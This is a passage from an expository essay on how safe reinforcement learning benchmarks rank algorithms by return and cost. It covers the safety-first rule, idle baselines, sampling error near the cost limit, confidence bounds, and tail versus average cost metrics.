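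Yang and colleagues state this last point explicitly. They check only whether normalized cost is below 1, and treat its exact value below 1 as irrelevant. This rule favors LexiSafe, which comes closer to the cost limit than LSPC-O. On the five Safety Gymnasium tasks, LexiSafe has an average normalized cost of 0.65 and an average return of 0.79, compared with 0.15 and 0.77 for LSPC-O. On the task with a running cheetah-like robot, both methods have a return of 0.97, but LexiSafe's cost is about seven times as high. Both are marked blue, whereas breaking the tie by cost would put LSPC-O first.

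Other papers describe a near-tie in words. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method meets the constraints on every DSRL task tested, with "competitive or higher returns" compared with its rivals. Like the safety-first rule, this claim puts safety before return. But "competitive" could mean a return that is 0.01 lower or 0.1 lower, whereas readers can check whether a result falls within a band of 0.05.

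### Ratios of return to cost

Some comparisons don't use the cost limit. Besides their colour-marked table, Ji and colleagues compare their own implementations of several algorithms with older ones by dividing the average normalized return over ten tasks by the average normalized cost. A higher ratio is better. Their version of PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 and OpenAI's earlier version 0.41, even though theirs broke the limit on three of the ten tasks and OpenAI's on two. Part of the difference comes from a higher average return, but the ratio also rewards their version for a normalized cost of 0.04 on a task where OpenAI's had 0.93, although both costs are safe.

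Among the four invented policies, such a ratio ranks Fast (25/27, or 0.93) above Careful (15/24, or 0.63), although Fast is unsafe. Reckless scores 0.33, and Idle has no score because zero divided by zero is undefined. A policy with a return of 3 and a cost of 1 would score 3 and rank above them all.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use a more elaborate ratio. Their method, SafeQIL, learns from a person's safe demonstrations and never observes the costs. Their comparison has no cost limit. Its reference point is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another standard algorithm that ignores safety. They choose the best method on each task in two steps:

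1. If every method has a higher cost than SAC, the one with the lowest cost wins.
2. Otherwise, the winner is the method with the best trade-off between the cost it saves and the return it gives up.

They measure the trade-off as follows, and exclude any method with a higher cost than SAC:

> ratio = percentage reduction in cost / percentage reduction in return

The fallback in step 1 resembles the third clause of the safety-first rule. It is never needed on the four tasks, because at least one method has a lower cost than SAC on each. SAC is a very lenient standard. On the Goal task with the Point robot, SAC has a cost of 49.15, and SafeQIL ranks first with a cost of 34.22. All five entries in the comparison, including two versions of one rival method, would be unsafe under the usual limit of 25.

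A worse defect is that the ratio misranks methods that lose little or no return. If a method has a lower cost than SAC and a higher return, its reduction in return is negative, so its ratio is negative and it would rank below every method that trades return for lower cost. A method that cuts cost by 1% and return by 0.1% would score 10, whereas the highest ratio in the reported results is 1.78, from a method that removed 98.6% of SAC's cost. Neither problem affects the reported winners, because every method in the comparison lost a substantial share of its return.

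Papadopoulos and Vouros also compute a cautious version of the ratio. It adds one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracts one from each average return, so that unstable methods do worse. On the task where a car-like robot presses buttons, the two versions disagree. These are the results for the three leading methods:

| Method | Return | Cost | Ratio | Cautious ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
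| SafeQIL | −3.81 | 70.11 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.14 | 98.15 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| VICRL | −14.12 | 34.65 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations, ranks first by the plain ratio. SafeQIL ranks first by the cautious ratio, which Papadopoulos and Vouros cite to justify highlighting SafeQIL, their own method. Under the safety-first rule with a limit of 25, all three methods would be unsafe, and VICRL, which is designed to infer the hidden constraint, would rank first because it exceeds the limit by the least. The same results therefore produce three different winners under three rules that all seem defensible. None of these rankings is reliable, because SafeQIL's cost has a standard deviation of 72.96 over three seeds, which is larger than the cost itself.

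### The limit first, then return

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) give the plainest recent statement of the safety-first idea in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They propose two algorithms, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, which discount future rewards more heavily after a violation, and test them on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. To interpret the results, they first check whether each method meets the task's cost limit, then compare return among the methods that do. This procedure includes the first two clauses of the safety-first rule but omits the third.

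Whether an algorithm passes the safety check can depend on when in training it is evaluated. On the Goal task with the Point robot, neither of the proposed algorithms was safe after one million steps. After three million, AS-SAC had a return of 18.1 and an average cost of 23.3, within the limit of 25. That margin of 1.7 is small compared with the reported spread of 11.4 around the cost, so the pass does not inspire much confidence.

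Milosevic and colleagues use a different procedure to summarize results across tasks. They plot return and cost separately, each as an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. From this plot, they conclude that VT-MPO has the best overall trade-off. Checking the limit first would require identifying the tasks on which VT-MPO was safe, and a mean that discards the highest costs can hide the tasks on which it was unsafe.

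Papers often use one method to compare algorithms on a single task and another to compare them across many. DSRL and LexiSafe mark a winner on each task, then report average return and cost for each group of tasks and mark those averages by the same convention. CRAX (Tomilin et al.) counts wins. The main results tables for Safety Gym, DSRL, Safety-Gymnasium, LexiSafe and SafeQIL give scores and, in most cases, mark the winners, but they do not convert the results to ranks and average the ranks.

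## What follows from giving safety absolute priority

Under the safety-first rule, no return is high enough to lift an unsafe policy above a safe one. The argument for so strict a priority has three premises:

1. The cost limit states a requirement.
2. No amount of return makes up for failing a requirement.
3. Once a policy meets the requirement, lower cost has no further value.

The first two premises put Careful above Fast, and the third puts Careful above Idle. Someone who rejects the second premise can let Fast's ten extra points of return outweigh its violation. Someone who thinks safety always comes first and every unit of cost matters gets the strict lexicographic order, which ranks Idle first.

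### Objections to the premises

A cost limit is easiest to treat as a requirement when it comes from outside the benchmark. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, a paper about training with a cost limit of zero, mention a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out, so the battery limits how much energy it may use. The usual limit of 25 time steps in hazards has no such outside source. Wagner and colleagues object to any positive limit when each unit of cost is a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person, because even one is unacceptable.

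Neither objection invalidates the rule, which works with any limit, including zero, but both narrow what a ranking establishes. If nobody needs the robot to stay under 25, the ranking shows how well algorithms keep to an arbitrary limit, and it is less useful to a reader interested in a different one.

Ray and colleagues support the second premise by appealing to engineering practice. They point out that standards for system safety already treat making a system safe as keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. They want to separate an agent's "do"s from its "don't"s, partly because the "don't"s carry over between jobs. A ban on striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that achieves high data throughput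 by flying too close to obstacles. Its policy is unacceptable, and the textbook concludes that safety is "not merely another reward term".

An obvious objection is that people trade safety against other goods whenever they set a limit. A city that lowers its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h accepts longer journeys in exchange for fewer deaths, but it doesn't lower the limit further to 5 km/h. A defender of the rule can answer that the city makes this trade once, when it sets the limit, and a driver caught at 33 km/h can't use the time saved as an excuse. This is a good answer when somebody has weighed the two sides, but nobody did so for the invented Goal-like task. A designer who saw the four results might reasonably raise the limit to 27 and choose Fast. Giving safety absolute priority gives a reason to keep to a limit once it is set, but it doesn't show that the benchmark set the right one.

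The third premise is Ray and colleagues' claim that safety requirements have a saturation point. Ji and colleagues build it into their main table, where the heading describes lower costs as better only beyond the limit. This can hide losses of safety. Wagner and colleagues trained existing algorithms with a limit of zero and again with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the higher limit made the algorithms much less safe without substantially raising returns. On the harder tasks, return rose modestly and safety clearly suffered. An evaluator who ignores all costs up to 15 would miss the loss of safety on the easier tasks, because every policy within the limit would look equally safe.

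A supporter of the third premise could reply that if 15 unsafe steps do real damage, the limit should have been lower. That is fair, but the disagreement is then again about whether the limit matches the real requirement.

### Policies that do nothing

The rule ranks a policy that does nothing above a useful one that slightly exceeds the limit. This happens in published results as well as in the invented example. In the LexiSafe comparison by Yang and colleagues, an offline method called FISOR has a normalized return of −0.04 and a cost of 0.00 on the swimmer task, while BC-Safe has a return of 0.51 and a cost of 1.07. On a task in which a four-legged "ant" robot must run, CPQ has a return of 0.03 and a cost of 0.02, while BC-Safe has a return of 0.65 and a cost of 1.09. In both cases, the rule favours a method with a return close to the lowest reference value over one that exceeds the limit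 by less than 10%.

Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo, is a more extreme case. These are Ray and colleagues' averages over the six Doggo tasks with a constraint:

| Algorithm | Normalized return | Normalized violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.021 |

PPO-Lagrangian ranks above CPO, although it earned no return and CPO earned slightly more than half of PPO's. CPO's violation of 1.065 means that it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignores cost. PPO therefore did better than CPO on both return and violation.

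An owner choosing between these two policies would do well to leave the robot switched off, and in that sense PPO-Lagrangian deserves to rank above CPO. But switching a robot off takes no training, and Ray and colleagues trained each Doggo agent for 100 million steps. The ranking is sound evidence about deployment, but it is no evidence that PPO-Lagrangian has learned to do the task safely.

The difficulty seems to lie in learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time, though doing nothing could still be the best available result if no safe policy can do the task. In Ray and colleagues' other results, Doggo learned to walk with ordinary reinforcement learning, and constrained algorithms made progress with simpler robots. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) found the same pattern on Doggo's easier Goal task, where PPO had a return of 38.76 and the five safe algorithms had returns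 between −0.65 and 0.28. That paper attributes the pattern to an inherent conflict between reward and cost.

A year later, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) reported that its algorithm, LAMBDA, solved this task in two million steps while staying within the limit. LAMBDA learns a model of its surroundings and trains its policy largely on experience simulated by that model. Its result shows that a safe policy can walk to goals, even if it earns less than an unconstrained one, so the earlier algorithms' returns were near zero because they failed to learn such a policy.

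### Minimum returns and idle baselines

One remedy is to require a minimum return. Idle already ranks below every safe policy that earns more, so a minimum changes the order only if it moves Idle level with or below unsafe policies. With a minimum of 5, only Careful of the four policies would pass both the safety and return tests, and an evaluator could treat the other three as failures.

The driving benchmark nuPlan works this way. It tests driving software in simulations that start from recorded traffic (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or if it makes too little progress, which according to *Driving is a Game* (2025) means less than 20% of the human driver's. Without the progress condition, a parked car would score well, because nuPlan does not penalize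 a stationary car when others hit it.

Just above the minimum, though, a very slow car still does well. Drives that avoid all the serious failures get a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1: keeping a safe time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). Suppose that a car makes 21% of the human driver's progress and is otherwise perfect. Its score is:

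> (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.21 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.75

A car that matches the human driver's progress but fails the time-to-collision test scores 11/16, or 0.69. A slow car that makes only 19% of the human's progress would score 0 because it falls below the minimum. This rules out staying parked, but a car can still meet the minimum while driving very slowly.

Wagner and colleagues apply a minimum in safe reinforcement learning itself. They measure safety probability, the share of episodes with no cost at all, and safe reward, the average return after setting the return of every episode with any cost to zero. Their table marks the highest safety probability only among algorithms whose safe reward is positive. Here are five of the 11 algorithms on the hardest Goal task with the Point robot, all trained with a cost limit of zero:

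| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO (their own) | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| RCPO | 0.00 | 12 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 0.86 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | −2.2 | 0.88 |

C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, has the highest safety probability, but its negative safe reward disqualifies it. CPO and RCPO are disqualified for the same reason, so TRPO-Lagrangian has the highest safety probability of the eligible algorithms. Its safe reward is only 0.09, which shows that a minimum of zero can admit a policy that is barely useful. RCPO's safe reward is even closer to zero. With standard deviations over five seeds of 0.29 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.37 for RCPO, these results don't show that the first really meets the minimum or that the second really falls below it.

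A robot that stands still can also serve as a baseline. On this task it would have a return of 0, and a cost of 0 if it started clear of the hazards. It would dominate RCPO, CPO and C-TRPO. Under the safety-first rule with the usual limit of 25, it would rank third out of 12, behind SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. This is a harsh test, because training with a limit of zero probably made the algorithms unusually cautious. Still, readers who saw the idle robot in third place would immediately understand how little the algorithms below it had achieved.

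An idle baseline is the better remedy for most benchmarks. It needs no threshold, and adding it leaves the order of the other algorithms unchanged on that task. Evaluators should run it like any other policy, because standing still is not always safe. Safety Gym's Button tasks, for example, include moving obstacles that the robot must avoid.

### The jump at the limit

If Fast's cost fell from 27 to 25, Fast would rise from third place to first. If its cost then rose to 25.01, it would drop back to third, below a robot that stands still, whether its return was 25 or 25,000.

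*A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* argues that the rule can misjudge candidates near the feasibility boundary, because it ranks a slightly infeasible candidate with a better objective value below every feasible one. The paper discusses the ε-constrained method, which relaxes the limit, as a remedy, but says that this avoids incorrect evaluations only "to some extent".

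This criticism is about searching for a solution. Discarding a design slightly outside the feasible region may slow the search, because that design can be a useful starting point for a better one inside the region. Even there, the practical harm may be small. In *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, Deb's plain rule had a lower average error than the ε-constrained method on at least nine of 14 test functions, mostly by small margins, when the constraints changed by a medium amount.

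A finished ranking doesn't use Fast as a starting point for anything. The objection to the jump must then be that a violation of 0.01 is too small to matter so much, and a tolerance looks like the natural answer. The next table gives Fast's place among the four policies as its cost changes, with everything else held fixed:

| Fast's cost | Place with no tolerance | Place with a tolerance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
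| 25.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 25.01 | 3 | 1 |
| 27.00 | 3 | 1 |
| 27.01 | 3 | 3 |

The tolerance moves the jump from 25 to 27 but doesn't change its size. A larger tolerance would move it further. There may be other reasons for a tolerance, such as uncertainty in the measured cost, but it can't make the ranking change gradually.

Any rule that ranks Fast above Idle when Fast's cost is low, and below Idle when it is high, must have a switching point in between, a cost at which their order reverses. The safety-first rule is distinctive because its switching point is the same for every return. To soften the jump, the switching point would have to rise with return, as it does when an evaluator deducts a finite penalty for each unit of violation. But return would then compensate for violation, which the second premise forbids, so anyone who accepts that premise must also accept the jump.

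### Return among unsafe policies

When two policies both exceed the limit, the safety-first rule ignores their returns. It would rank a policy with a return of 0 and a cost of 26.9 above Fast, which has a return of 25 and a cost of 27. The three premises don't require this. Under them, return can't make up for failing the requirement, but both policies have failed it, and ranking Fast higher would not excuse its failure.

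The clause matters most when the limit is strict and the task is hard. All 11 algorithms in Wagner and colleagues' Goal experiment are unsafe under a limit of zero, so the rule ranks them by cost alone. C-TRPO comes first with a return of −2.5, which is lower than an agent would get by standing still, and SB-TRPO ties for sixth. Under a limit of 25, the same results would put SB-TRPO first and C-TRPO seventh, last among the safe algorithms. Wagner and colleagues' demand for zero cost may be right for robots that work near people, but combined with the safety-first rule, it means that return doesn't affect the ranking on tasks where no algorithm achieves zero cost.

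It is reasonable to order unsafe policies by violation, because a developer may want to know which algorithm came closest to the limit, and a policy at 27 may need less further work than one at 60. But return is also useful to that developer. Ray and colleagues leave unsafe agents unordered, which avoids rewarding an unsafe policy for doing nothing but makes the ranking incomplete. A compromise is to order unsafe policies only where one dominates the other. Fast would then still rank above Reckless, while SB-TRPO and C-TRPO would remain unordered under a limit of zero.

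### The incentive to be cautious

Researchers who expect a safety-first ranking have a reason to tune their algorithms for caution. Near the limit, a small increase in cost can lower an algorithm's rank by many places, while a small decrease in return often doesn't change it. Because measured costs vary between runs, they can protect a good rank by aiming below the limit and giving up some return. With Lim and Yoo's safety margin, CPO had a lower return but met the cost limit of 25, so it ranks higher than CPO without the margin.

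Such tuning can be easy. SB-TRPO has a setting called the safety bias, which controls how much of the largest available cost reduction each update must achieve. When Wagner and colleagues varied it between 0.6 and 0.9, higher values gave safer policies but less reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear. They used 0.75 on every task in their main comparison. An author who instead chose a separate value for each task, after seeing where the limit fell, could raise the rank of the same algorithm.

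There is no direct evidence here that authors actually do this; it is an inference from the rule. The closest evidence comes from nuPlan, where Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving. Software that avoids collisions and stays on the road may score better than software that tries to drive like a person. This shows that a scoring system can favour caution even when it requires a minimum amount of progress, but not that anyone has tuned software to exploit it.

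Some of this caution is welcome, since a robot with a margin below the limit is less likely to exceed it in use. But the ranking doesn't show whether an algorithm lost return because it handles the task badly or because its authors chose a wide margin. Publishing return and cost at several settings of the safety bias, or at several training limits, would distinguish these two causes.

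## Deciding whether a policy counts as safe

Under the safety-first rule, evaluators first label each algorithm safe or unsafe, and that label can decide whether it ranks first or near the bottom. They assign the label by averaging the algorithm's costs over a limited number of episodes and seeds and comparing the average with a cost limit. Different seeds, a different cost statistic or a different limit could reverse the label.

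### Sampling error near the limit

Suppose that an algorithm has a true cost of 24, averaged over all possible seeds, and that the limit is 25. The algorithm is safe, but the costs of individual seeds vary around 24 with a standard deviation of 5. An evaluator who averages n seeds gets a figure with a standard error of 5/√n. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance of a wrong label is:

> P(average > 25) = P(Z > (25 − 24) / (5/√n)) = P(Z > √n / 5)

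Here Z is a standard normal variable. The chance is about 36% with 3 seeds, 26% with 10 and 14% with 30, and reducing it to 5% takes 68 seeds. An algorithm with a true cost of 26 would pass as safe equally often.

Suppose two algorithms both have a true cost of 24, and the evaluator trains three seeds of each. The chance that exactly one of them gets the label "unsafe" is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%. In those cases, the ranking under the safety-first rule would depend on a safety difference that doesn't exist, and return would be ignored. With 30 seeds of each, this would still happen 24% of the time.

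Running more evaluation episodes helps when a single policy's cost is concentrated in a few episodes, though it doesn't help with variation between seeds. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 240 in the tenth. Its true cost is 24, just under a limit of 25. In an evaluation of 100 episodes, 11 bad ones are enough to push the average over the limit, and the chance of at least that many is about 42%. Even with 2,000 episodes, the chance of wrongly labeling the policy unsafe is about 26%.

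The number of seeds an evaluator needs also depends on the task. In the seed study by Tomilin and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval with ten seeds was about ±5% of the average on the Goal and Circle tasks, but around ±30% on three harder tasks, where some runs never learned a useful policy. At a cost of 25, those intervals would be roughly ±1.25 and ±7.5, though the percentages pool return and cost. They chose ten seeds because the interval narrows only slowly beyond five. Ten is a sensible compromise for estimating averages, but it is too few to decide whether an algorithm is safe when its cost is very close to the limit.

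Many safe algorithms are designed to use up the cost they are allowed, so their costs often end very close to the limit. On the easiest Goal task in CRAX, five of the eight algorithms ended with costs between 24.8 and 25.2. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, had the highest return, 37.2, with a cost of 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The safety-first rule therefore ranks PPO-Lagrangian first and FOCOPS fifth, although their costs differ by only 0.2. In a separate test, Tomilin and colleagues trained FOCOPS with the same settings on three seeds, and its cost was 25.0.

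Rounding can also hide whether a policy counts as safe. On the hardest version of a task in which a robot arm reaches for targets, CRPO has a return of 140.0 and a printed cost of 25.0, while FOCOPS has 125.4 and 24.2. CRAX requires a cost strictly below 25 and lists no wins for CRPO at this level, so CRPO's unrounded cost must have been 25 or slightly more. A reader could not tell this from the scores alone.

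Some published labels are weaker than they look. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, present PbCRL, which learns what counts as unsafe from people's comparisons between pairs of recorded runs. They compare it with PPO-Lagrangian, which has access to the true costs and serves as an upper bound on performance. The results are averages over five seeds, with the reported spread of the costs:

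| Task | Limit | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | PbCRL return | PbCRL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 4.82 ± 0.91 | 2,367 | 4.66 ± 1.03 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 4.88 ± 1.02 | 2,659 | 4.62 ± 0.97 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 5.03 ± 1.93 | 5,247 | 4.85 ± 1.21 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 20.70 ± 1.91 | 23.41 | 18.50 ± 2.03 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 ± 5.00 | 3.20 | 34.86 ± 3.13 |
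| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 ± 5.20 | 8.73 | 37.51 ± 5.65 |

In all 12 entries, the spread is larger than the distance between the cost and the limit. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, dividing them by √5 gives the standard error of each average. The distance is still less than one standard error in every entry except PbCRL on Goal.

The safety-first rule gives each method three wins. PPO-Lagrangian loses on Humanoid, Goal and Push because it exceeds the limits by 0.03, 0.70 and 1.17. It has the higher return on every task, so it would win all six if it counted as safe on those three. The data don't support either the 3–3 or the 6–0 score with much confidence.

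### Labelling by an upper confidence bound

Evaluators can put the burden of proof on the algorithm. Instead of asking whether the measured cost is within the limit, they ask whether an upper confidence bound on the true cost is:

> safe if average + 1.645 × standard error ≤ d

If the normal curve is a good fit, an algorithm whose true cost is exactly at the limit will pass this test only 5% of the time. The next table compares the bound with the plain label for two algorithms with true costs of 24 and 26. The limit is 25, and the calculation treats the standard deviation between seeds as known, again at 5.

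| Seeds | Plain label: cost of 24 fails | Plain label: cost of 26 passes | Bound: cost of 24 fails | Bound: cost of 26 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 36% | 90% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 26% | 84% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 14% | 14% | 71% | 0.3% |

Under the bound, the unsafe algorithm almost never passes, but the safe one usually fails. With ten seeds, an algorithm needs a true cost of about 22.4 to have an even chance of passing. Being this strict is reasonable if wrongly calling an algorithm safe could hurt somebody. It is harder to justify in a benchmark, where a safe but variable algorithm would rank below one that does nothing.

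Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, applied such a bound to real policies. Their method picks out recordings that look safe and trains a policy to imitate them. They tested it on 15 DSRL tasks with five seeds each. Episode costs are often far from normally distributed, so they used a bound that holds whatever the distribution is, due to Maurer and Pontil:

> upper bound = m + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

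Here m is the average cost over n episodes, V is the variance of the episode costs, B is the highest cost an episode could have, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Haroon and Fleming set B to 1,000 and δ to 0.1. The last term allows for rare disasters that did not occur during the evaluation. With 100 episodes, it is about 71, so no policy could pass if the cost limit were 25. Even a robot that never touched a hazard would need 281 episodes to pass. Haroon and Fleming therefore ran 2,000 new episodes for each trained policy, which reduces the last term to 3.5.

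By average cost, their method was safe on 12 of the 15 tasks. The bound was within the limit for every seed on ten. The two tasks that account for the difference show different sides of the bound:

| Task | Average cost | Upper bound for the worst seed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton2 | 18.40 | 26.1 | 25 |
| PointCircle1 | 20.96 | 65.8 | 25 |

On CarButton2, every seed had an average cost within the limit, so the bound probably rejected safe policies there. On PointCircle1, the bound correctly rejected the algorithm. Two of the five seeds had costs of 27.6 and 59.1, but the average across all five was below 25 because the other three had costs between 4.7 and 7.3. Three of the ten possible sets of three seeds have an average above 25, so if only three seeds had been run, the algorithm's label would have depended on which three they were.

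The same experiment gives some reason to trust plain labels. When Haroon and Fleming replaced their 100 episodes per policy with 2,000, none of the 15 task labels changed. The additional episodes were needed to prove that policies were safe, but not to get the labels right. Most of the average costs in this experiment were well away from the limit, unlike those on CRAX's Goal task.

A bound of this kind covers one trained policy, which is what someone deploying that policy needs, but not the policy that the next seed would produce. Haroon and Fleming checked whether features of the selected recordings could identify bad seeds in advance, and each feature explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost. A ranking of algorithms therefore needs a bound that also accounts for variation between seeds.

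Another option is to label an algorithm safe if its upper bound is within the limit, unsafe if its lower bound is above the limit, and undecided otherwise. FOCOPS would be undecided on CRAX's Goal task, as would most of the entries in Li and colleagues' comparison. The safety-first rule can't rank undecided algorithms, but an evaluator could publish two rankings, one counting them as safe and the other counting them as unsafe. If two algorithms are in the same order in both rankings, the evidence for that order is solid.

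### Average cost, tail cost and frequency

So far the label has depended on average cost. Here are three more invented policies, each with a cost limit of 25. Steady has a cost of 26 in every episode. Uneven has a cost of 14 in half its episodes and 30 in the other half. Rare has a cost of 0 in 90% of its episodes and 240 in the other 10%.

| Policy | Average cost | Tail cost (worst 10%) | Episodes over the limit | Average excess per episode |
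|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 26 | 26 | 100% | 1 |
| Uneven | 22 | 30 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Rare | 24 | 240 | 10% | 21.5 |

The excess in the last column is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's violation instead compares its average cost with the limit, so a safe policy like Rare can have a large excess. Uneven is best by average cost, Rare by frequency, and Steady by tail cost and excess. Steady is also the only one of the three that is unsafe by the usual label.

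The appropriate statistic depends on the harm. If every unsafe time step wears down a part by the same amount, the average measures the damage. If any episode over the limit means scrapping the robot, the frequency of such episodes is a better measure. Tail cost is appropriate when one very bad episode is much worse than many mildly bad ones.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far average and tail cost differ for standard safe algorithms, including SAC-Lagrangian, which is Soft Actor-Critic with a running penalty on cost. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and defined its tail cost as the average cost of the ten worst episodes. A policy is "tail-safe" if its tail cost is within the limit of 25. For the Goal task with the Point robot, they averaged results over three or four training runs.

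| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Tail cost | Safety-first place by average cost | Safety-first place by tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 1 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 3 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 4 | 3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 5 | 5 |

CPO is the only safe algorithm by average cost, so it ranks first despite its low return. Its worst ten episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost, and the other 90 average less than 6. By tail cost, none of the five algorithms is safe, and CPO drops to fourth. The gap between average and tail cost was larger for OQ-SAC, a method that penalizes predicted tail cost. On a task where the robot pushes a block, its average cost was 20 but its tail cost was 204, because nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes.

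A safety label is of little use for ranking if no algorithm can earn it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the Goal task. As they tightened the constraints, return fell towards zero, but tail cost stayed above about 130. When they reduced the number of hazards to one, in a test with a single seed, tail cost was still 40.9. But on tasks where simulated walking, running and hopping robots must stay below a speed limit, several methods were tail-safe with a good return.

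Some of this comes from using the same limit for both statistics. Tail cost can never be lower than average cost, so the same limit is always stricter when applied to tail cost. Someone who accepts an average cost of 25 might well accept a tail cost of 50 or 100. With a tail limit of 120, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian would count as safe on the Goal task and CPO would not. An evaluator who switches to tail cost therefore also has to choose a new limit.

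Evaluators must also choose the size of the tail. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the average cost of the worst half of episodes. On a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, CPO had an average cost of 13.23 and a worst-half cost of 24.47, just within the limit of 25. Its worst-tenth cost must be at least as high and may well have exceeded the limit. A smaller tail also makes the estimate noisier. Tetteh and Fleming's figure for each policy is based on ten episodes. Eckel and colleagues ran only ten episodes in total, so their worst-half figure is based on five.

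Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe on a task only if every seed is tail-safe. This rule changes which method wins on the two-legged walker task. OQ-SAC had an average tail cost of 10.7 and a return of 1,617, while SAC-Lagrangian had a tail cost of 6.8 and a return of 1,273. If safety were judged by the average over seeds, both would be safe and OQ-SAC would win on return. But one of OQ-SAC's five seeds had a tail cost of 28.3, so OQ-SAC counts as unsafe and SAC-Lagrangian wins.

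The every-seed rule catches bad runs that an average would hide, as on PointCircle1. But it is harder to pass with more seeds, so it is fair only if all methods are run with the same number. If each seed has a 90% chance of passing, a method with three seeds passes 73% of the time and one with five passes only 59% of the time. On PointCircle1, OQ-SAC had five seeds and SAC-Lagrangian had three. If only three of OQ-SAC's five seeds had been run, there would have been a 40% chance of missing the bad one.

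Frequency and excess can also disagree. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task by using a record of their earlier episodes, without further training. Safe AD learns to do this by imitating a teacher's behaviour. Their own method, A-Lag, adds a penalty on actions with a high predicted cost and adjusts it after every episode. Each test has its own cost limit, which they draw at random. The average excess has two factors:

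> average excess = share of episodes over the limit × average amount over the limit in those episodes

On two tasks where a robot has to run without breaking a hidden speed limit, the factors point in different directions:

| Robot | Method | Episodes over the limit | Amount over, in those episodes | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
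| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |

With the ant robot, A-Lag breaks the limit about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so the two methods tie on excess. With the cheetah robot, Safe AD breaks the limit less often, but A-Lag has lower excess and lower average cost. Changing only the penalty can improve one measure and worsen the other. With the ant robot, switching it on lowered the frequency of A-Lag's violations from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised its average excess from 1.56 to 2.23. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting both frequency and excess.

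Policies that are safe on average can still exceed the cost limit often. Haroon and Fleming calculated upper bounds on the share of episodes over the limit of 25, using 500 episodes per task pooled from five seeds. On CarGoal2, the policies trained by their method had an average cost of 17.33 and passed the strict bound on average cost, but the upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit was 26%. Pooled over all 15 tasks, the upper bound was 22.4% for their method and 24.3% for BC-Safe, which imitates only recordings that stayed within the limit.

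None of these statistics depends on the order of events within an episode. A robot that spends 24 consecutive time steps in a hazard has the same cost as one that touches 24 hazards for one step each. In 2024, Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes the two, though for training rather than for the finished policy. They find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divide it by the episode's length, and take the highest value in each batch of episodes. They then average these values over a stage of training, or over the worst tenth of the batches in that stage.

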